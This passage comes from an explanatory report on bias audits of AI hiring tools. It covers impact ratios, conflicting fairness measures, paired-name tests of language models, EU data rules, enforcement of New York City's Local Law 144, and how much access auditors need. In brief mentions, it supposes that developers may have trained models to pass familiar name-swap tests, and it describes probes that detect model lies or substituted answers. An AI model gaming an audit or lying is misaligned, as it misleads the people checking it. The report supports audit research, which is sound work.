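| Job 1, a tenth the size | 40 of 80 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | 1.2 |

If the auditor combines the jobs, the vendor passes easily. The combined result doesn't help a Black applicant for Job 1, who was not competing for Job 2. The pymetrics data showed the same effect in real decisions.

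But looking at each job separately makes the samples smaller. With 100 applicants for Job 1, the ratio is still 0.70, but chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly a quarter of the time, so the auditor can't rule out chance or conclude that the tool is fair. At these rates and with this mix of applicants, *z* reaches 1.96 only at about 270 applicants, more than many employers get for a single job. One solution is the Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines the evidence from many jobs with few applicants but compares applicants only with others who applied for the same job.

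An auditor who tests hundreds of jobs must also account for false alarms. With a cut-off of 1.96, about one fair job in 20 will show a significant gap by chance. After Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, the share of positions with adverse impact fell from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. They note that the uncorrected figures may still matter to a regulator, which can investigate the employers where a disparity appears.

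### People the audit does not count

Many applicants don't state their race, and the usual ratio simply ignores them. Suppose another 100 people applied for the two jobs above and left the question blank. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the combined rate for Black applicants would be 190 of 500, or 38%, and the ratio would fall from 0.95 to 0.76. If the tool had accepted them all, the ratio would be 1.16. So missing answers from 100 of 1,500 applicants are enough to turn a comfortable pass into a possible failure. In general, if a tool accepted *a* of a group's *n* known applicants and *x* people did not state their group, the group's true selection rate is somewhere in this range:

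*a* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (*a* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Gerchick and colleagues applied this reasoning to 116 bias audits that companies had published under New York City's law on hiring software. In 83% of the audits, race or sex data was missing for some applicants. Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The researchers accept that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure was 28%.

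Employers are even less likely to know who has a disability, and many audits do not cover disability. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of experiments with fictitious applications, which found that discrimination against disabled, older and less attractive candidates was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. The paper also cites an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed disability-related awards. Even if an audit did cover disability, a single ratio for all disabled applicants would be of limited use, because a timed game that is difficult for someone with a hand tremor may be no problem for someone who is deaf.

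Comparisons by race and by sex can also miss people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a tool recommends 60 White men, 40 White women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. The rate is 50% for men, for women, for White applicants and for Black applicants, so every ratio is 1.0. But the ratio of the rate for White women and Black men to the rate for the other two groups is only 0.67. Researchers found a similar pattern when a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés, in another experiment that Keita and colleagues cite. The model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. Testing for such patterns requires a lot of data, because dividing applicants into smaller groups increases the role of chance.

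Finally, an audit counts only people who applied. For Job 1, the tool rejects 130 of 200 Black applicants. If 60 of those 130 had heard that their chances were poor and not applied, the selection rate would be 70 of 140, or 50%. The impact ratio would then be 1.0, even though the tool would have selected no more Black applicants. A tool can also discourage people from applying directly, for example by requiring a video that some disabled people find hard to record.

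### Wrong decisions and useless scores

A tool can select every group at the same rate and still be less accurate for some groups. It might recommend the most capable half of the White applicants and a random half of the Black applicants. The impact ratio would be 1.0, but a capable Black applicant would have only an even chance of being recommended. An auditor would find this by comparing error rates, such as the share of capable people in each group whom the tool turns down. This is fairly easy for face searches, where a tester knows who is in each photograph, but hard for hiring, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done the job.

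A bias audit may also not test whether the score is useful. Software that picked applicants at random would do well on impact ratios, given enough applicants, but would not help the employer choose among them. US law usually requires an employer to show that a test is related to the job only after someone has shown a disparity, so an employer may never have to justify a tool that rejects people for no good reason but at similar rates across groups.

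### Why fairness measures conflict

An auditor generally cannot avoid these problems by requiring a tool to satisfy several measures of fairness at once, because doing so is generally impossible when the groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group than of the other would do the job well. The following invented example has 100 applicants from each group and a tool that is equally accurate for both.

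| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 60 | 30 |
| Capable applicants recommended | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Other applicants recommended | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Total recommended | 56 | 38 |
| Share of those recommended who would do the job well | 86% | 63% |

The error rates are identical, but the impact ratio for Group B is 38 ÷ 56 = 0.68, well below four-fifths. A recommendation also means less for Group B, since over a third of the people recommended would not do the job well. The reason is simple algebra. If *b* is a group's base rate, *t* the share of capable people the tool recommends and *f* the share of other people it recommends, then:

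selection rate = *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*

share of those recommended who are capable = *bt* ÷ [*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

If a tool recommends the same share of capable applicants in two groups, and the same share of unsuitable ones, but the groups differ in how many of their applicants are capable, its selection rates can be equal only if it recommends capable and unsuitable applicants at the same rate. It then cannot tell them apart. For any tool that recommends some capable applicants, the share of recommended applicants who are capable can be equal across the two groups only if the tool never recommends anyone unsuitable.

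The vendor could fix the ratio by recommending 18 more people from Group B. But only six capable people in that group have not already been recommended, so at least 12 of the 18 would be unsuitable, and *f* for Group B would rise from 20% to at least 37%. The vendor could instead recommend fewer people from Group A, but it would then turn down capable applicants.

An auditor therefore has to choose which measure matters most, and that depends on who a mistake would harm. In a police face search, a false match can lead officers to question an innocent person, so the rate of false matches is an obvious priority. In hiring, American law begins with selection rates, which can be calculated without knowing who would have been good at the job.

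A measured difference in base rates can also be misleading. If an employer measures success by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors rate one group too harshly, that group's base rate will look lower than it is. The American health-care software had a similar flaw because it used spending as a measure of need.

### Testing language models with matched applications

An auditor testing a language model can avoid the problem of missing records by inventing applicants. In a paired test, the auditor gives the model two applications that differ in only one signal, such as whether the applicant's name is much more common among Black or White Americans, and compares the answers. Economists have long tested human recruiters this way.

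Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran one of the largest tests of this kind in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 in total. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their first and last names. The researchers told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether the applicant should go forward to a phone interview.

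Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers affect the result. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, only the White applicant got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black applicant did in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Chance would almost never produce such a lopsided split. Gao and colleagues point out that the gap is larger than the 1.6 points Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. But none of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those gaps were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four had no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the 12 later models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

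An ordinary bias audit would usually miss effects this small. With a gap of 2.12 percentage points, the impact ratio stays above 0.8 as long as the tool accepts more than about 11% of the favoured group. A paired test can detect such a gap because it removes every other difference between the applicants.

Even so, the average understates how often the name mattered. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest racial gap, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. The size of the gap implies that roughly 1,460 of these favoured the White applicant, so most of the differences cancelled out. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries that four models wrote for applicants with different names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language changed slightly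 with the name, mainly in the most extreme cases. When the researchers had a model judge candidates from the summaries, its judgements were unstable in both directions, which a conventional fairness audit might miss.

The result also depends on what the auditor asks the model to do. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They had five older models estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of the models was GPT-4o mini, from 2024. Gao and colleagues had found that most models released since then were more likely to advance women, so a model may do well on one task and badly on another.

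Keita and colleagues, however, varied more than the name. Male versions called the applicant "decisive", for example, where female versions used words like "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers changed the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four, where they explained between about a third and three fifths of the gap. Much of the gap therefore came from how the résumé described the person. That may still harm women if people do describe them in such terms.

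A signal may also fail to convey what the auditor intended. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicants' backgrounds, the models nearly always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but they recognised only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones, mostly answering that they could not tell. An audit that only compares male names with female names can also miss a model's reaction to names in general. *Fairness Is Not Enough*, an audit from 2025, included résumés with no name as a control. It reports that one model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the résumé had a name, whether male or female, while another gave a well-qualified candidate a higher score when either kind of name was present.

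### What paired tests cannot show about real use

A real employer writes its own instructions, adds information about the company, sets a passing score and may have a recruiter read the results. Any of these can change the outcome. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Gao and colleagues used one fixed set of instructions, asked for one-word answers and switched off the GPT-5 models' step-by-step reasoning. Most of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models they tested were smaller, cheaper ones, and the newest dated from April 2026. They base their claim that bias changed direction after 2023 on a single model from that year.

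More fundamentally, a paired test detects only a reaction to the signal the auditor changes. Suppose a model marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment. More women than men have such gaps, so the model may well have a disparate impact on women. But in a paired test both applicants have the same gap and get the same score, so the model passes. To find the problem, the auditor would need to compare outcomes for real applicants. Game-based tests like those from pymetrics also have no name to swap.

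### Permission to use sensitive data in the EU

An auditor who studies real applicants has to know which groups they belong to, and European data-protection law makes that difficult. It puts racial or ethnic origin, health and political opinions among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only on narrow grounds. Sex and age are not special categories. An auditor in the EU can therefore usually compare men with women, but may have no clear legal basis for comparing ethnic groups, or disabled people with others. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines this as a clash between data protection and non-discrimination law.

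The EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to process special categories of personal data to find and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to developers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Its preamble explains that a deployer's actions can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that score applications for public permits.

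A company may use the data only if it cannot do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict and document who sees the data, and delete it once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The European Commission had proposed that the processing need only be "necessary", but the Council and the Parliament raised this to "strictly necessary", according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The EU's data-protection bodies had asked for strict necessity in January, the National Law Review reported.

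The company must not transfer the data to other parties or let them access it, which complicates third-party audits. On a strict reading, an outside auditor could not see individual records of applicants' ethnicity and would have to rely on the company's totals. The regulation does not specify whether an auditor who works under contract inside the company's systems counts as another party. The duty to delete the data also makes it harder for a later auditor to check the original figures.

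The amendment permits companies to look for bias but gives them no new duty to do so. Article 4a states that it creates no obligation for the developers and deployers the amendment added. Developers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias, but for hiring tools it applies only from 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their developers substantially modify them. Until the duty applies, a company has some reason not to look for bias, since it may find a disparity that it would have to correct or defend in court.

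In the United States, the data may become scarcer as federal workforce reporting ends. The EEOC's July proposal (2026) covered six reports, including the EEO-1, from which New York City's audit law takes its list of groups.

### Do vendors improve after a published audit?

In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial facial analysis software that guesses whether a face is male or female, and publicly named the companies behind it as IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the same companies' software again to see whether the publicity had made a difference.

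All three had released new versions within seven months. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall but 31.37% for darker-skinned women, and Kairos's were 6.60% and 22.50%.

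This suggests that publicly naming companies pressured them to fix their products, and that competitors the auditors had not named faced less pressure. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so their software may have been improving too. The retest also used the same photographs of members of parliament, and a company can tune its software to a benchmark it knows about without improving it as much elsewhere.

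Later evidence is harder to interpret. New York's yearly audits should show whether tools improve, but Gerchick and colleagues found reports for both 2023 and 2024 in only 13 cases. The reports often gave no version number, so it was hard to tell whether a ratio had changed because the vendor changed the tool.

In tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and a model from March 2026 had no detectable gap. The researchers think changes in training probably explain this, but they have no evidence that published audits prompted those changes. Swapping names is the most familiar test of bias in hiring, and developers may have trained their models to pass it. An auditor who changes only the name would miss bias against a dialect. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language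 models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English.

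## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The law is the best-documented test of compulsory AI audits because researchers have since searched for the audits, analysed them and interviewed auditors, and state officials have audited the department.

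### Which employers and tools the law covers

The law binds employers and employment agencies, which usually cannot see how the tools work. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool and share it with customers, but the employer is liable if nobody has done one. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), the law targets employers mainly because the city has power over those within its borders, while most vendors are based elsewhere. US employment law also focuses on the employer's decision.

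The law covers jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and fully remote jobs attached to such an office. It applies to early screening as well as final decisions, but only for people who have applied for a specific job or are being considered for promotion. It therefore doesn't require an audit of software that searches a database of résumés and invites some people to apply.

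The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decision and two other criteria 30% each. It would stop applying if the employer kept the same software but cut the score's weight to 30% and raised the others to 35% each. The law firm Fisher Phillips says employers can properly regard themselves as exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role.

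The law also covers a tool only if a computer chose at least some of its inputs and their weights. Groves and colleagues point out that this excludes a formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate. Other laws would still forbid a deliberately discriminatory formula, but nobody would have to audit it.

The department revised its rules twice after public comment. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments from the last round, in January 2023. Seven came from developers, six from employment law firms and 13 from civil society groups, but few from labour organisations. Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. The final version did, however, widen the definition of machine learning.

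### What employers must publish

The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The department's sample audit has 23 ratios. Including the combinations is a strength because separate comparisons by race and by sex can miss a disparity. But the law does not require auditors to examine age or disability, and they may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

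Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a recommendation. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is:

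impact ratio for women = (5 ÷ 100) ÷ (15 ÷ 100) = 0.33

The employer could publish the first figure and never calculate the second.

Local Law 144 does not require a tool to reach any particular ratio. According to the department's guidance, the law requires no specific action in response to a bad result, though employers must still obey the laws against discrimination. One of the department's sample audits covers an imaginary tool that scored 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish these figures and keep using the tool. The figure for Asian women is based on 12 people, and the rules do not require the auditor to test whether chance could explain it.

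Auditors must normally use records of real applicants. They may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers hire for different jobs. Combining records this way can hide disparities, as happened with the pymetrics data. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records, but the rules set no minimum share. A first-time user can rely entirely on other employers' records. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data, for which the department sets no standards. Auditors may not fill gaps by guessing applicants' race or sex.

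An auditor does not count as independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it also must not work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The department does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones, and the company being audited can pay for the audit.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using a tool, but a general notice on a careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process or a disability accommodation, if one is available. Local Law 144 does not require employers to offer an alternative.

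The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law is unclear about whether penalties apply per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement. Even that maximum could be much less than the cost of losing a discrimination case.

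### The search for published audits

About four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search as an applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students checked 391 employers, mostly firms that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships.

Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Another four audits and one notice came from employers with no vacancies in the city at the time. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both. The students often gave up after clicking through nearly 20 pages, and most of the documents they thought might be audits were something else, such as diversity reports or privacy notices.

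The evidence does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such software, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where nobody can find it. It may also be ignoring the law. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they cannot tell how many of the others are violating the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

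The employers' answers support this interpretation. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, wrote to them for the researchers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

A longer search also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding their 116 audits, which companies had published in 44 reports by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98% of these companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this comparison doesn't show what share of companies comply either. A public register would have made the search much easier,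 but the city doesn't keep one, and employers do not have to send their audits to anyone. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's results.

### What the audits reported

The first results looked reassuring because only nine of the 386 impact ratios Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because one audit can contain many ratios. If low ratios occurred at random at the rate Wright and colleagues found, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios each would contain at least one. All the low ratios in the later study involved race, alone or in combination with sex.

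The published audits may also not be typical. In interviews for Groves and colleagues' study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then did not publish the results. Wright and colleagues identified an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

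The law requires employers to publish bias audit results, but it doesn't protect them if a rejected applicant uses a bad result in a lawsuit. Employers therefore have a motive to hide bad results, and their lawyers may reasonably conclude that a penalty for not publishing is the smaller risk.

Some published audits showed little about how the tool worked in practice. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of reports used test data. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results did not measure the hiring tool. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

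Reports based on real applicants could also be hard to interpret. Those posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for HireVue tools had many identical figures, probably because they drew on the same analyses. The law may well permit this, since employers can pool their data, but someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell how much of the result reflects JetBlue's own hiring. In 62% of audits, the researchers could not identify which job the employer used the tool for.

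Companies nevertheless made broad claims about the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when race or sex data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

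### Auditors and the companies they depend on

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 about how the audits worked in practice. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. Wright and colleagues add that employers and their auditors usually lack access to the vendor's internal systems and training data, so auditors often cannot explain the disparities they find.

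The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues found that auditors filled four roles and offered different services in each. Many auditors wanted to help clients reduce discrimination, but the law requires them only to produce a table of figures. To do more, they have to persuade the client to pay for advice on the model or on how the company manages it.

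The law created a market for audits. The 44 reports collected by Gerchick and colleagues covered tools from 22 vendors and named 11 auditors, although three firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports. Some vendors published audits that the law did not require, presumably because customers asked for them or because an audit helped sell the product. Without the law, outsiders would probably have seen very few of the figures in these reports.

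The law also created work for employers. JD Supra's *AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026* says that large employers find it easier to get an audit than to get one that matches how they use the tool. They have to establish whether the software screens, ranks or recommends people, which demographic data is available, and what to publish. An employer that does this conscientiously will learn something about its own hiring, but it will also bear costs and legal risks that a competitor can avoid by deciding that the law does not cover its tool.

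There is less evidence that the tools improved. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly the company's recruiters treated them, and no law requires an audit of recruiters. Wright and colleagues conclude that the available information cannot show whether the city's law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

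### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to law firm DLA Piper's note *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two in two years, according to an IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's phone line for public services. Three quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of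 breaking the law. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

Better telephone routing would solve only part of the problem. The department asks people who complain to name the tool and describe its type, but an applicant whose employer gave no notice is unlikely to know either. Even an applicant who suspects software was involved cannot tell how much weight the employer gave it, and therefore whether the law applied. DCWP enforces only the duties to audit, publish and notify, so people who think a tool discriminated against them must go to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

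The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

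Even a perfect review of those companies would have missed the employers most likely to be breaking the law, those that had published no audit. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, which listed only companies with published audits.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence means little, since few people could complain successfully and the department had hardly looked for violations itself. Limited resources are a better defence, because a proper investigation has to establish how each employer uses its software.

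The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also said it would consult the technology office, interview people and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it said it might review some.

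Wright and colleagues had attributed the weak enforcement partly to the law, which they said gave the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller found that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. If so, the department could look for violations without a change in the law.

### Enforcement in 2026

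The department's leadership changed soon after the Comptroller's report. Its new commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani is Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, the law firm Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance.

By November the department had more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) by WilmerHale, another law firm. WilmerHale expects more complex investigations based on data, and notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. It lists algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions among Levine's early priorities, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves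 towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before a city council hearing on AI in October.

This could help Local Law 144, but a more active department is not necessarily checking bias audits. In one early campaign for job seekers, DCWP warned employment agencies about illegal fees, which are easier for applicants to notice than a biased score. The new staff would help most with bias audits if the department started looking for violations without waiting for a complaint, which it earlier refused to do. It could then demand records from employers that have published nothing and find out whether their tools are really exempt.

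The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and public report on how algorithmic and employment decision tools affect employees. State bills described by Fisher Phillips would close the exemption for tools that do not play the predominant role in a decision. They would also let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, so enforcement would no longer depend on one city department.

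Federal changes have weakened one of the pressures that Local Law 144 relied on. Wright and colleagues explain that the law was supposed to work through publicity, applicants' choices and the risk that the EEOC would investigate an employer with a poor ratio. The EEOC has since stopped using disparate impact in enforcement. It has also decided to end workforce reporting, and the law takes its list of groups from those reports. Unless the city amends the law, employers may dispute which groups an audit has to cover.

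## How much access does an auditor need?

New York's auditors could find a disparity in applicants' records, but they usually could not look inside the vendor's tool to explain it. How much access an auditor needs depends on the question, because measuring whether a hiring tool favours one group takes different evidence from finding out why it does, or from checking that the vendor answered honestly during the audit.

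### What an auditor can ask for

Besides black-box and white-box access, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "grey-box" and "outside-the-box" access. Grey-box access gives an auditor partial information about a model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. The table lists what an auditor of a hiring tool might ask for.

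| Access | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public use, through an ordinary account | How does the product treat customers? | How it behaves in cases that usage limits or terms of service keep the auditor from testing |
| Unrestricted queries | How does the system respond to any application the auditor invents? | Why it responds that way, and how it handles cases nobody tried |
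| Scores or probabilities | How close was each decision? | Which information produced the score |
| Model internals | What information does the model use, and what abilities does it have that normal use doesn't reveal? | Why the developer built it that way |
| Training data | Which groups are missing or over-represented? | How the finished model behaves |
| Documents and code | What did the developer try to achieve, and what did its own tests find? | Whether the finished model matches the documents |
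| Logs | What did the system do to real applicants? | What it would do to different ones |
| Staff interviews | Why did the developer make a particular choice, and where are the records? | Whether the answers are accurate |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that developers can train many different models on the same data, and some will be much fairer or more accurate than others. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the data alone how the finished model behaves. A description of the training procedure has the same limitation, but it can expose a questionable decision early. For example, around 2017, one part of Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content.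 The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the weights in 2017 could have asked the company to justify them.

In practice, access depends on who the auditor is. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a developer's own staff may see everything about the model. But the staff may not see how it behaves in real use, which outside researchers and users often notice first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a company using someone else's model typically has the logs and the instructions given to the model, but not its weights or training data. The paper calls this position "grey-box", but Casper and colleagues use the term differently. Because the label alone can mislead, an audit report should list exactly what the auditor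 received.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some frontier developers have given evaluators somewhat more than black-box access, letting them view the probabilities of a model's output or train the model further on examples the evaluators supply. But no company appears to have disclosed more than basic information about training data, or to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, the minimum under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

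### The argument over black-box audits

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, which lets them query the model and see its answers. Those answers are direct evidence about the system the developer plans to release, unlike training data or documents. The auditor can test situations that have not yet arisen and use the same test on tools that work in different ways. The developer does not have to reveal its code or data. Black-box access may be all the auditor needs to check a sufficiently specific claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a developer who claims that an image classifier stays accurate when images contain a certain amount of noise. An auditor can add that noise to test images and count the mistakes.

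Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones might cause trouble and can miss rare failures. An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for failures systematically. They can also train the model further, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that the developer had tried to remove.

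Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. If the auditor could show that nothing in the model's internal state distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not do this. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for examining a model's internal state are imperfect and still under development.

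The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that many audits need more than black-box access. Neither paper measures how much each additional kind of access improves an audit.

### Access, data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho set out to measure how much access an auditor needs. They treat access as one of three resources, alongside data, meaning the number of queries the auditor can make, and computing power, represented by the size of the auditor's own analysis model. That model, called a probe, is a small neural network that carries out the audit. It takes whatever information the auditor is allowed to see and produces an answer, such as an estimate of how differently a hiring tool treats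 two groups.

The researchers first choose an audit task for which they already know the right answers. They then train and test probes with every combination of access *ℓ*, number of queries *n* and computing power *p*, and record the best score, *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*). If two combinations get the same score, the auditor can swap one for the other:

*P*(*ℓ*₁, *n*₁, *p*₁) = *P*(*ℓ*₂, *n*₂, *p*₂)

An auditor with, say, a thousand queries and no internal access might do as well as one with a hundred queries and full internal access. A developer that wants to keep its model's internals secret could then offer more queries instead. If no number of queries lets an auditor without internal access do as well, extra queries can't replace that access.

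The researchers applied the method to three tasks.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's task | Estimate how far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups | Decide whether the developer reported the model's answer to a different input | Decide whether a model's reply is a lie |
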